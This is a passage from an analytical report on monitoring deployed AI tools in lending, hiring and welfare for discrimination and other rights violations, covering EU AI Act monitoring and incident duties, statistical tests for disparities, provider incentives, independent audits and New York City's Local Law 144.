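If the 100 lenders pool their data and find the three-point gap, they have shown that chance is an unlikely explanation, but the gap is still only evidence, like the hiring tool's June rankings. Its main legal use is early in a case, when a claimant can, if national law allows it, use statistics to help establish facts that suggest discrimination. The other side must then prove that it did not discriminate, as the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed in *Meister*.

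The lender will usually try to justify the gap, for example by arguing that its tool favours people with stable incomes and that more majority applicants have them. An analyst can check whether the gap disappears among people with equally stable incomes. If it does, income stability explains the gap but does not by itself justify it. A court still has to decide whether a stable income matters enough for a small loan, and whether the lender could have protected itself in a way that excluded fewer minority applicants.

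US employment law makes this last question explicit. An employer whose selection procedure has a disparate impact must show that the procedure is job-related and a business necessity. Even then, the procedure is unlawful if an alternative would serve the employer's legitimate interests with less discriminatory impact. Liu and colleagues show that even when the outcomes for rejected people are missing, an analyst can sometimes construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and has approval rates at least as equal, whatever those outcomes would have been. An employer or lender would find it hard to defend its existing tool against such an alternative, but the method is new, and Liu and colleagues are still working on software and real applications.

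Comparing outcome rates between groups cannot detect violations of some rights. If a welfare office stops benefits on the strength of a fraud score and never lets claimants respond, it may deny all of them a fair hearing, yet a test would find no disparity because everyone is treated the same. A tool that treats people as objects to process can likewise offend human dignity without treating any group worse than another. An office could count appeals or measure how long caseworkers spent on each file, but neither figure would establish that a hearing was fair. Reading ten refusal letters might reveal more than a test on 36,000 decisions, particularly if all ten gave the same stock reason.

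Providers and deployers are unlikely to monitor risks they haven't thought of, and they may overlook some fundamental rights. FRA interviewed a small sample of 38 providers, deployers and experts in five EU countries. The companies and public bodies mostly mentioned discrimination and data protection. Nobody in education mentioned the right to education, and nobody in law enforcement mentioned the presumption of innocence, even though one of the tools estimates whether people who report crimes are lying.

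### Sensitive data and proxies

Comparing a lender's approval rates by group requires knowing which group each applicant belongs to. Age and sex are fairly easy to establish, since they often appear in an application or can be guessed from it. Ethnicity, religion, disability and sexual orientation are harder because EU data protection law treats them as special categories of data, which organisations may process only in limited circumstances. This restriction is meant to protect people from discrimination, but it can also prevent a lender from detecting discrimination in its own decisions.

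The 2024 AI Act let providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the European Union moved this permission to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. They reasoned that bias can also result from what deployers do, and that it can occur in systems outside the high-risk category. The processing must be strictly necessary, and it must meet six conditions:

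- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively.
- The organisation restricts re-use of the data and protects it with strong security, including pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
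- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data and why other data would not have been enough.

The ban on access by other parties makes pooling harder. Read literally, it prevents 100 lenders from sending their applicants' ethnicity to the provider, and it could keep the data from an outside auditor. But the comparison needs only four numbers from each lender: the applications and approvals in each of the two groups. Sharing these totals would probably be lawful, unless a group is so small that a total reveals something about an identifiable person. A lender could also keep the totals after deleting the individual records, which would help if its retention period is shorter than 36 months.

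The extension also "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems still have a separate duty to look for it, but deployers can choose not to. Deployers have some reason not to look, since the work brings security duties and paperwork, and may produce evidence that a rejected applicant could use in court.

Digital-rights groups object to the permission itself. In June 2026 nine organisations, including Amnesty International and AlgorithmWatch, published a joint position, EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026). They argue that the new rule risks making sensitive data a normal part of AI development, and that pseudonymisation is weak protection because advanced AI tools can work out whom the records describe. They also point out that systems outside the high-risk category are exempt from most of the Act's requirements, so authorities will find it harder to detect misuse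 of the data.

In January, Europe's data protection authorities accepted that such processing may sometimes be necessary, but the wider legal basis for it was a central concern for them, Pingen reports in *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards*. According to Mondaq, they recommended allowing the processing only where strictly necessary and where the risk from bias is serious enough. The final text requires strict necessity but sets no threshold for how serious the risk must be.

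The objection about systems outside the high-risk category seems the strongest, because the permission to hold sensitive data there comes without most of the Act's supervision. The objection about pseudonymisation is a reason to keep as few records as possible, as briefly as possible, which the conditions already partly require. But if lenders were refused all access to sensitive data, those that want to check for bias would have to guess who belongs to which group.

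Some organisations already use a proxy to guess a missing characteristic. A provider of hiring software told FRA that it tests for ethnic bias by comparing nationalities, since CVs often omit ethnicity. The provider said that nationality is not a very good proxy but that it has nothing better. Guessing may not avoid the legal limits on using sensitive data, because data that indirectly reveals someone's ethnicity can itself count as sensitive.

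A proxy can also hide much of a disparity even if it classifies most people correctly. Suppose the lender guesses ethnicity from surnames, correctly identifies 80% of minority applicants, and wrongly labels 5% of majority applicants as minority. It classifies 94% of people correctly, but because the majority is so much larger, more than half of those it labels as minority belong to the majority. If its mistakes are unrelated to who gets a loan, the three-point gap shrinks to about 1.3 points, and the time one lender needs to detect it grows from three years to more than nine. A lender that knows the proxy's error rates can correct its estimate of the gap, but it still needs the extra data. The mistakes may also be related to the lending decisions. If the tool disadvantages people with recognisably foreign surnames, a surname proxy misses the minority applicants whom the tool treats better,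 and so exaggerates the disparity for the group as a whole.

A poor proxy can make a tool appear to favour a group that it disadvantages. A deployer of a tool that predicts prisoners' behaviour told FRA that audits had found no bias, but an expert told FRA that the tool appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher risk scores, while giving foreign prisoners lower scores than nationals. If this is right, an auditor who used nationality as a proxy for ethnicity would have counted any Roma prisoners who are citizens as part of the majority, and would have concluded that the tool favoured minorities.

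## The case for monitoring by the provider

A lender with 1,000 applicants a month needs about three years to detect a three-point gap in approval rates, while 100 lenders that pool their totals need about 11 days. The provider that sold them the software is often the only company in contact with all 100, which is the best reason to make it responsible for finding violations after the audit. The provider also has the results of January's tests and can keep every version of the system since, so if a retailer shares its June applications, the provider can run them through the January version to see whether an update pushed older applicants down. It can then correct the fault for every customer with one update, whereas a court ruling against one retailer may change only that retailer's practices, perhaps years later.

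EU law requires manufacturers of medical devices to follow their products after sale and report serious incidents, and the AI Act extends this approach to high-risk AI. According to Recital 155 (in the version on artificialintelligenceact.eu), monitoring is meant to help providers learn from how their systems perform in use, correct problems in good time, and deal with the risks of systems that go on learning after sale.

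A provider knows less about its system if another company made the main component. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with development and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to draw up compliance questions for a hiring system that uses an outside company's general-purpose model to read CVs, score applicants and produce a shortlist. The system's provider is legally responsible for the whole system, but it depends on the model's developer for much of the technical information it needs to show compliance, both before and after the sale. If the rankings change, the provider may be unable to tell whether its own scoring rules or the underlying model caused the change. But it can still detect a disparity by counting who gets shortlisted.

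### From a signal to a correction

Much of the evidence comes from logs, the records that a high-risk system generates automatically as it runs. The European Commission's text of *Article 26* requires a deployer to keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, normally at least six months. For a retailer with 1,000 applicants a month, six months of logs cover 6,000 decisions, including 300 on minority applicants if they make up 5% of applicants. With only 300 such decisions, the retailer has about a 21% chance of detecting a three-point gap. A provider that wants to compare this June with last June must therefore ask its customers to keep their logs for longer, or collect totals from them every month.

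*Article 72* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires each provider to collect and analyse data on its system's performance "actively and systematically" while the system is in use. The provider must write a monitoring plan before the first sale and include it in the technical documentation. Where relevant, the monitoring must cover interactions with other AI systems, such as when a hospital alarm relies on another vendor's risk score. However, the provider has to check only whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. It doesn't have to check whether the system's decisions about people are lawful, and Article 72 doesn't mention comparisons between groups.

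The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a template. The 2024 Act empowered the Commission to impose a harmonised template, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union made it voluntary so that providers could design monitoring to suit their own organisations. Many providers will probably still fill in a table of outcomes by age and sex if the template includes one, but few are likely to add such a table themselves.

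Deployers hold much of the data that the provider needs. They must monitor the system based on the provider's instructions for use, so a provider that wants monthly totals for each age group can ask for them in those instructions. However, banks can satisfy this duty by following the existing rules on their internal governance, and police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data, so the provider of a police tool may learn little about how it performs in real cases.

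If a deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff follow the instructions, it must also stop using the system and tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay. If it identifies a serious incident, the Act's term for a reportable event, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, from September 2025, interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

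A deployer that warns the provider also tells the authority, so the provider can't keep the warning to itself. But a retailer that sends a warning may have to stop using its tool, and the warning gives the authority evidence that the retailer itself may have discriminated. So many retailers will be slow to conclude that they have anything to report.

The provider then has to judge whether its system caused the harm, and must report the incident if this is reasonably likely. Under the draft guidance, the test is whether the harm would have occurred in the same form without the incident or malfunction. Indirect causes count, as when a tool discards qualified applicants because of their gender and the employer considers only those who pass.

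This test is awkward to apply to a statistical disparity. If a tool shortlists 30% of majority applicants and 27% of equally qualified minority applicants, about three of every 73 minority applicants it rejects would have been shortlisted without the gap, but nobody can tell which three. A provider that waited for an individual victim might never report anything, so it makes more sense to ask whether the tool caused the overall gap. If the tool recommended both groups at the same rate and the recruiters then favoured the majority, it probably did not. The draft also excludes harm that results from users' wrong and unexpected use of the system, so a provider could argue that the exclusion applies if a retailer has used an applicant screener to decide promotions.

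The European Commission's text of *Article 73* requires the provider to report an incident as soon as it has established a link, or a likely link, between its AI system and the incident, and at most 15 days after it, or in some cases the deployer, learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A widespread infringement is roughly a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states, so a discriminatory hiring tool used across Europe could fall under the two-day limit. A provider that needs more time can send an incomplete report first.

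The provider must also investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. It can repair a discriminatory tool as soon as it has given notice. The draft guidance counts software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified logs as possible alterations. A provider that retrains its tool every month could routinely destroy evidence unless it saves each version with its settings and data. If it rents its model from another company, it may be unable to save the model.

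The authority has seven days from the provider's report to take appropriate measures. Under EU product law, these can include withdrawing or recalling a product that poses a serious risk. The authority must tell the European Commission about the incident immediately, and if the incident concerns fundamental rights, it must also inform the bodies that enforce those rights.

Suppose the retailer realises on 5 June 2028 that its tool is lowering the rank of applicants over fifty. The retailer tells the provider by 6 June, the provider reports by 20 June, and the authority acts by 27 June. The procedure takes at most 22 days, but the deadlines do not limit how long the tool can discriminate before the retailer notices. If the retailer took three years to notice, the procedure would add only about 2% to the delay.

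Some providers report to the Commission's AI Office instead of a national authority. The 2026 amendments gave the office sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. The first category has exceptions, including AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the courts. A company that builds a hiring tool on its own general-purpose model would therefore report to the AI Office, while a vendor that licensed the model for the same purpose would report to the authorities of the countries where the incident occurred.

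The deadlines and evidence rules are the same in both channels, but the information may end up in a different country. The AI Office must pass it to the market surveillance authority where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a tool from a provider in Ireland discriminates against applicants in Portugal, the information goes to the Irish authority. The rule on informing rights bodies also applies, but the amendment doesn't specify whether the AI Office must tell the Irish bodies, the Portuguese ones or both. A national authority that suspects a problem can ask the AI Office to look into it, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will act.

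### Whether the duties already apply

Articles 72 and 73 have formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable*. The 2026 amendments postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, and these two articles are in Chapter IX. But according to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, incident reporting starts later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

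The central bank's dates are the better guide to what providers have to do. The duties apply to high-risk AI systems, but Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, and the requirements that providers have to monitor against are both in postponed sections. The deployer's duties to keep logs and send warnings also start on the later dates, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26*. The Annex III list, which includes hiring, takes effect only through Article 6, although an authority could argue that the list already makes a hiring tool high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 therefore have practically no effect before December 2027, and a provider whose hiring tool discriminates today has no duty under the Act to report it.

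Some tools will escape the duties even after that date, because the exemption for older systems also covers monitoring and reporting.

The postponement at least gives the Commission time to finish its guidance on incident reporting, which was due by 2 August 2025. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, the Commission invited comments until 7 November 2025. Latvijas Banka still calls the guidance a draft, and some of the guidance's lists of examples end in blank placeholders.

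### What a workable monitor would measure

Monitoring for rights violations requires several kinds of data, because no single figure would reveal every way a system can go wrong. The most basic are outcome rates by group. Each month, every customer could send the provider the numbers of applicants and shortlisted applicants, broken down by age group, sex, and combinations of the two, such as older women. Customers would have to count the totals for ethnicity themselves, because the provider is generally not allowed to see the individual records.

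Customers should also report how often staff overrule the system. If caseworkers used to overrule one fraud flag in five and now overrule one in fifty, either the tool has improved or they have stopped checking it. Appeals can help show which. If claimants now win 5% of their appeals, the tool may well have improved, but if they win 40%, the caseworkers are probably letting mistakes through. People who appeal aren't typical of everyone the tool flags, so a change in their success rate is more informative than the rate itself.

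None of these figures would show how applicants rejected by a hiring tool would have performed. A retailer could find out more by interviewing one in fifty of its low-ranked applicants, chosen at random, and hiring the good ones. This would take some of the recruiters' time but give the provider better data for retraining.

Drift detectors can give an earlier warning, since they compare the data entering the system now with the data from the audit and don't have to wait for outcomes. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index:

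PSI = Σ (current share − audited share) × ln(current share / audited share)

The sum runs over categories such as age groups. Suppose people over fifty made up 10% of applicants in the audit and now make up 20%. The index is 0.1 × ln(2) − 0.1 × ln(0.8/0.9), or about 0.08. By a common rule of thumb, anything under 0.1 needs no action, so the provider would do nothing even though the share of older applicants had doubled. It would do better to set its limits according to the harm a shift could cause and to track each group's scores separately. Even a good drift detector would miss a violation that begins when staff stop checking the tool, because the data entering the system stays the same.

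Monthly testing also produces false alarms. When nothing is wrong, a test at the 5% level still gives a false alarm one time in 20. Over twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, and with five independent comparisons a month it is 95%. Staff who must investigate all these alarms will soon stop taking them seriously. The provider could instead retest all the data collected so far each month, but the chance of a false alarm in the first year would still be roughly 20%, and it would keep rising as long as the testing continued.

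Sequential tests solve this problem because they remain valid however often the provider looks. Suppose that the tool approves 30% of majority applicants, a rate the provider knows precisely, and the provider wants to know whether the minority's rate is only 27%. It starts the tool's score at 1. For each minority applicant, it multiplies the score by 0.27/0.30, or 0.9, if the tool approves the applicant, and by 0.73/0.70, or about 1.043, if the tool rejects them. If the minority's true rate is also 30%, the average multiplier is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 1.043, which is 1. The score then has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the provider checks it after every applicant. If the true rate is 27%, the score reaches 20 after about 1,370 minority applicants on average. If 100 lenders each had 50 minority applicants a month, they would together receive that many in about eight days.

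This test works best if the disparity exists from the start. While the tool treats both groups equally, the score tends to shrink towards zero, so it has further to climb if the tool begins to discriminate later. The provider can avoid this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But a score that is repeatedly reset will eventually reach any threshold by chance, so the provider supplying the 100 lenders should set a much higher threshold. With a threshold of 1,000 and new totals every day, it can expect a false alarm about once every eight years and would detect a new three-point gap after about 17 days on average.

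A provider should also monitor each customer separately, because one of them may have altered its copy of the tool. If each customer has only 50 minority applicants a month, a threshold of 20 gives a false alarm about once every 13 years per customer, or about eight a year across all 100 customers. At that threshold, detecting a new three-point gap at a single lender still takes 19 months on average.

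An alarm doesn't show what caused a disparity or whether it is unlawful, so someone has to examine it. The 15-day reporting limit starts when the provider or deployer becomes aware of an incident, but Article 73 doesn't define when a statistical pattern counts as awareness. A provider could leave an alarm unread for months and claim that it knew of no incident, so the monitoring plan should name the person who reviews alarms and set a deadline for each review. That person should also read a sample of individual files, because none of these tests would detect a welfare office that never lets claimants respond to a fraud score.

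### Why a provider might prefer not to look

A provider that monitors carefully will find more to report than a competitor that tracks only average accuracy. Suppose a tool has a disparity, and finding, reporting and correcting it would cost the provider €2 million in repairs, compensation and lost customers. If somebody else exposed it first, the cost would be €10 million. A provider that doesn't look pays only if somebody else exposes the disparity, so not looking is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below 20%. This calculation leaves out most of the harm, which falls on the rejected applicants.

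Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, model a similar problem as a game. A vendor decides how open its system will be to checks and how much to spend on reducing harm. A deployer then decides how closely to monitor the system. The regulator needs evidence to punish the vendor, and is more likely to have it when the system is more open and the deployer monitors it more closely. The vendor makes its system exactly as open as the rules or its customers demand, because going further would cost money and produce evidence against itself. The deployer monitors less when changing vendors is expensive, because it then has less use for what it finds.

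In the paper's worked example, the probability of harm is 60% if the vendor spends nothing on reducing it. The vendor reduces the probability to 37% if customers find it hard to leave, and to 27% if they can leave more easily. For society as a whole, eliminating the harm altogether would be worthwhile.

In the model, a duty to report incidents increases the provider's spending only in proportion to the share of incidents that reach the regulator in a form it can act on, multiplied by the penalty the provider can expect. Burnat and Davidson explain that both depend on coverage, causal attribution, timeliness, the regulator's capacity and sanctions for failing to report. Mediocre performance on a few of these is enough to make the duty ineffective. Suppose a provider detects half of its incidents, attributes half of those to its system and reports 80% of the incidents it attributes, and the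 regulator has enough staff to act on half of the reports. Only 10% of incidents then lead to action.

Under Burnat and Davidson's equations, if customers find it hard to leave and the penalty parameter is 0.4, a duty that leads to action on 10% of incidents reduces the probability of harm only from 37% to about 34%. If 90% of incidents led to action, the same penalty would reduce it to about 5%. They did not fit the example to real data, so the size of the effect is only illustrative.

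The model may even overstate how well Article 73 works, because it assumes that a fixed share of incidents reaches the regulator. That share depends partly on how hard the provider looks for incidents. For example, a provider that never compares results across groups can truthfully tell the regulator that it knows of no disparity.

One reply is that the Act also penalises providers that don't look, since failing to monitor is an infringement even if the system has harmed nobody. Breaches of many of the Act's duties carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (or lower, for smaller companies). These duties include the deployer's duty to warn but not the provider's duty to report. A national authority can still punish a provider that lacks proper reporting procedures, because the provider's quality management system must include them, and member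 states can set penalties for other breaches. The AI Office's power to fine is clearer, because the 2026 amendments let it impose fines on this scale for a breach of any applicable provision.

It is easier to punish a provider for having no monitoring plan than for having a weak one. But an authority could ask for the test results as well as the plan. A provider that had run a test at the 5% level every month for five years should have had some false alarms, even if its tool was perfectly fair. The chance of none in 60 independent tests is about 5%, so a record with no alarms would justify a closer look.

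Liability could also encourage providers to look for violations. In Burnat and Davidson's model, it works even if the regulator has little evidence, because the vendor's costs are tied directly to the harm. But they present this as a benchmark, not a description of current law. The Commission formally withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in October 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to new products from 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of fault, but victims still have to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. Discrimination alone doesn't count as damage under the directive, so it is little use to an applicant who has lost only the chance of a job. She could sue the retailer under equality law, but only if she found out that the tool had treated her unfairly. The retailer might then try to recover its losses from the provider.

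The law can also make reporting safer. EU whistleblower rules protect employees who report breaches of the AI Act, so a data scientist whose manager ignores an alarm can go to the authority, and her employer can't lawfully retaliate. When authorities set a fine, the Act also requires them to consider whether the company itself reported the breach. Suppose leniency reduced the cost of finding and reporting the disparity from €2 million to €500,000. Looking would then be cheaper than not looking whenever the chance of outside discovery was above 5%, rather than 20%. Leniency is limited, though, because an authority that reduces its own fine still can't waive the claims of the people the tool rejected.

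## The case for repeated independent audits

An independent auditor doesn't have to pay for repairs, compensation and lost customers when a hiring tool turns out to discriminate, so it has less reason than the provider to avoid looking for discrimination. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", given how badly this has worked in other industries. A second argument is that a single audit can't show whether a system still respects fundamental rights after it changes. Berendt and colleagues, writing for the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany, compare AI systems to vehicles, which have to pass further safety inspections once they are on the road. Their example is hate-speech filters, which have to detect new slurs and coded insults.

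Berendt and colleagues base their case against self-assessment mostly on harms that journalists and civil society groups exposed after internal checks had failed to. These cases show that outsiders can find such harms, but they are weaker evidence for hired certifiers, because the journalists and civil society groups chose their own targets and the companies weren't paying them. Berendt and colleagues count all of these groups as third parties, along with academics and affected communities, provided that they don't depend on the organisation they examine. The paper also accepts that an outside audit can't guarantee that a system is safe.

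### What the Weizenbaum Institute proposes

Berendt and colleagues want the German government to press for a delegated act that would require outside audits of the high-risk systems that providers now assess themselves, such as those used in hiring, credit and welfare. Auditors would examine these systems before and after they go on the market.

The Commission can move these uses to the notified-body route, but a certifier could check the quality system and documentation without ever looking at the retailer's June rankings. Requiring regular tests of how a tool treats real applicants would probably need new legislation.

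The institute also wants affected people to take part in audits. The AI Act doesn't explicitly require providers to consult them when managing risks. It also doesn't explicitly require this of the public bodies and companies that must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before using it. Berendt and colleagues recommend public funding for pilot projects, and participatory audits even for some systems outside the high-risk category. Participation could help reveal harms that an audit misses because nobody thought to test for them. For example, older jobseekers might tell the auditor that long service with one employer seems to count against them, and the auditor could then compare results across age groups.

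The institute recommends mandatory external re-auditing or continuous monitoring, with a central register of audit results. Authorities, affected people and, where appropriate, the public could consult the register. The proposal doesn't specify how often audits should happen or which changes should trigger a new one.

### When the auditor should return

There are four main ways to decide when to test again. The table shows how each would handle three ways a hiring tool can start to discriminate after its January audit.

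| When the auditor tests | The provider updates the model | Different people apply | Recruiters stop questioning the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| At fixed intervals | Detectable at the next audit | Detectable at the next audit | Detectable at the next audit, if it covers recruiters' decisions |
| After a reported change | Detectable soon after the update | Missed | Missed |
| When a condition of the certificate fails | Detectable if the certificate names the model version | Detectable if it sets limits on the mix of applicants | Detectable if it sets limits on how often recruiters disagree |
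| Continuously, through an interface | Detectable within days or weeks | Missed, unless the test applications change too | Missed |

Fixed intervals are the simplest to enforce, because an authority needs only a calendar to see that an audit is late. But an auditor who analyses a whole year's decisions together can miss a recent change. Suppose a tool shortlists 30% of applicants in every age group until the end of September, and then only 12% of those over fifty. Its rate for the older group over the calendar year is 25.5%, or 85% of the rate for younger applicants. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) describes the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would pass that test at an annual audit in January, despite three months of shortlisting older applicants at 40% of the younger rate. The next audit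 would catch the problem 15 months after it began. An auditor who examined each quarter separately could see it in the first January, but would have a quarter of the data for each comparison.

Audits triggered by a change focus effort where a new fault is most likely, but they only happen if somebody reports the change. A vendor that rents its model may not know that the model has changed, as Facchini's experience with gpt-4.1 suggests.

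Brundage and colleagues propose live certification, in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its configuration. When one of these changes materially, the certifier flags or downgrades the certificate until somebody has reviewed the change. A certificate for a hiring tool could also list the makeup of the applicant pool. If people over fifty made up 10% of applicants in the January test, the certificate might lapse once they exceed 15%. The closure of a rival chain could push their share past that limit and trigger a review, even though nobody had modified the tool. The AI Act's definition of substantial modification doesn't cover such a case.

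However, the provider or deployer would usually have to measure these conditions and admit that one had failed. Brundage and colleagues also acknowledge no consensus exists on how large a change should trigger recertification. A downgrade also needs a practical consequence. A welfare office can't stop processing claims while it waits for an auditor, but it could have a caseworker check every fraud flag from scratch.

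Continuous testing through an interface would work much like Facchini's experiment. Every week, an auditor could send the hiring tool the same applications, changing only the applicants' ages, and check whether the scores change. The auditor would not need data from retailers or need to know how rejected applicants would have performed. But the vendor has to allow the tests, and it could recognise the repeated applications and treat them differently. The tests also don't cover the retailer's cut-off or its recruiters' decisions.

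These methods can be combined. Brundage and colleagues recommend matching the frequency of each check to how fast its subject can change:

- Once or twice a year, auditors would examine slow-moving things such as governance and safety culture.
- Training runs, releases and incidents would each trigger a review.
- Automated monitoring would continuously cover the fastest-changing things, such as a model's behaviour through its interface and the way people use it.

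This principle was written for the leading AI developers, with risks such as cyberattacks and stolen models in mind, and not for welfare or hiring tools, but it still makes sense for a hiring vendor. An auditor could review the vendor's testing procedures every year and each major update when it comes out, while software compares shortlisting rates every month.

### Judging whether an update made things worse

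An auditor who returns after an update may have to decide whether the update widened or narrowed the gap between two groups. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, used simulations to test how reliably an audit can do this. They updated a model at regular intervals over ten reporting periods and kept a frozen copy of the original. In each period, an audit ran both versions on the same 1,250 new cases with known outcomes and compared each version's gap in true-positive rate between two groups. For a hiring tool, the true-positive rate would be the share of suitable applicants it accepts.

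The audit averaged the difference between the two versions' gaps over the ten periods and put a 95% interval around the result. It found that updating had reduced the disparity if the whole interval lay more than half a percentage point below zero, and increased it if the whole interval lay more than half a point above zero. Ceross and Zhu repeated the audit 100 times for each of 20 simulated update histories. Because they had built the simulated populations, they could calculate the real change closely and check each finding against it.

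The comparison covered several ways of constructing the interval. The percentile method redraws the audit sample at random 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting estimates. The basic method uses the same redraws but reflects the interval around the original estimate. A third method also reflects the interval, but it redraws smaller samples and rescales the results. Suppose auditors estimate that the gap fell by 1.9 points, with a percentile interval from −3.0 to +0.5, which is inconclusive because it includes zero. The basic interval runs from −4.3 to −0.8, so the auditors would conclude that the gap fell, even though both intervals use the same data and are 3.5 points wide.

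| Method | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Reductions wrongly declared | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 0 | 1,919 |
| Basic | 376 | 43 | 13 | 1,581 |
| Basic with smaller samples | 508 | 64 | 20 | 1,428 |

The basic method gave nearly five times as many correct verdicts as the percentile method, but 14 times as many wrong ones, including wrongly declared reductions. Among audits that reached a verdict, 3.7% were wrong with the percentile method and 10.3% with the basic method, rising to 11.2% with smaller samples. The third method wrongly declared 20 reductions, and in eight of those cases the disparity had grown by more than half a point.

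Chance differences are one source of error because they make equal groups look unequal. In another of the study's examples, the frozen model treats both groups identically, but with 500 people in one sample and 2,000 in the other, the estimated gap averages about two points. Subtracting this false gap makes the update look better than it is, so a real increase of five points appears on average as about three. Averaging over more periods makes the estimate more stable but doesn't remove this error.

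The counts in the table come from one simulated setting that Ceross and Zhu selected for closer study. In some other settings the basic intervals were more reliable, so the counts don't show that the percentile method is always safer. But they do show that an auditor can produce more verdicts from the same data simply by changing the method, which matters if a client is paying for a verdict. Ceross and Zhu recommend fixing the decision margin before seeing the results. A regulator could require auditors to fix the method in advance too, and accept "inconclusive" as a result. The percentile method gave that result in 96% of the simulated audits in the table, even with 12,500 cases in each.

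The gap between two groups can shrink even when results for one of them get worse. Ceross and Zhu compared updated and frozen models on US Census employment data. When every record counted equally, updating reduced the average gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points, but the rate for Black people rose by 0.56 points. When the records were weighted to represent the population, updating increased the gap by 0.53 points. Auditors should therefore report each group's rate as well as the gap.

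### New York City's yearly bias audits

Under *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), New York City has required yearly independent audits of some hiring and promotion tools since July 2023. Employers and employment agencies must have an independent auditor test a tool within the year before they use it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool. The employer still chooses the auditor, although *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) notes that the auditor must not have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool and must have no financial interest in the organisations that did.

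The main measure is an impact ratio, which divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. Auditors calculate it for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. They don't have to test for age or disability discrimination, so an audit could meet every requirement without measuring whether the tool disadvantages older applicants. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

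For tools that give scores, the law instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, argue that this can't reliably detect bias because it ignores the rest of the distribution. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but the retailer interviews only the top 10%, nearly all of whom are men. The impact ratio is still a perfect 1. Filippi and colleagues worked for Holistic AI, which sells such audits and would have to carry out the test they criticised.

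*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for published results, and by early November 2024 they had found 116 audits in 44 reports from 31 organisations. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had posted one. The others didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether it applies to them. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other judgements. A retailer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40% and the recruiter's impression 45% could therefore argue that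 it needs no audit.

The audits that did appear were often hard to use for detecting change. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but 2024 follow-ups for only 13 of them. Some employers or auditors replaced the old audit with the new one at the same web address. Without version numbers, readers could not easily tell whether a changed result came from a changed tool. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, which would have prevented them from detecting a bias that began later.

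The data had other problems. Auditors could pool several employers' data, and readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the audit. In at least one case, the auditor used a random number generator to create the scores it tested. Race or sex was missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. If all the applicants with missing data belonged to whichever group was being compared, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. If they instead resembled the other applicants, 28% could have been.

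Still, 53% of the audits reported at least one ratio below 0.8. The law therefore led to some possible problems being disclosed, although it didn't require anyone to fix them.

### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and received two in that period, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's blog post. Other complaints may never have reached the department, since DLA Piper reports that 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline did not. According to the blog post, the staff made only 12 test calls, so the percentage is a rough estimate.

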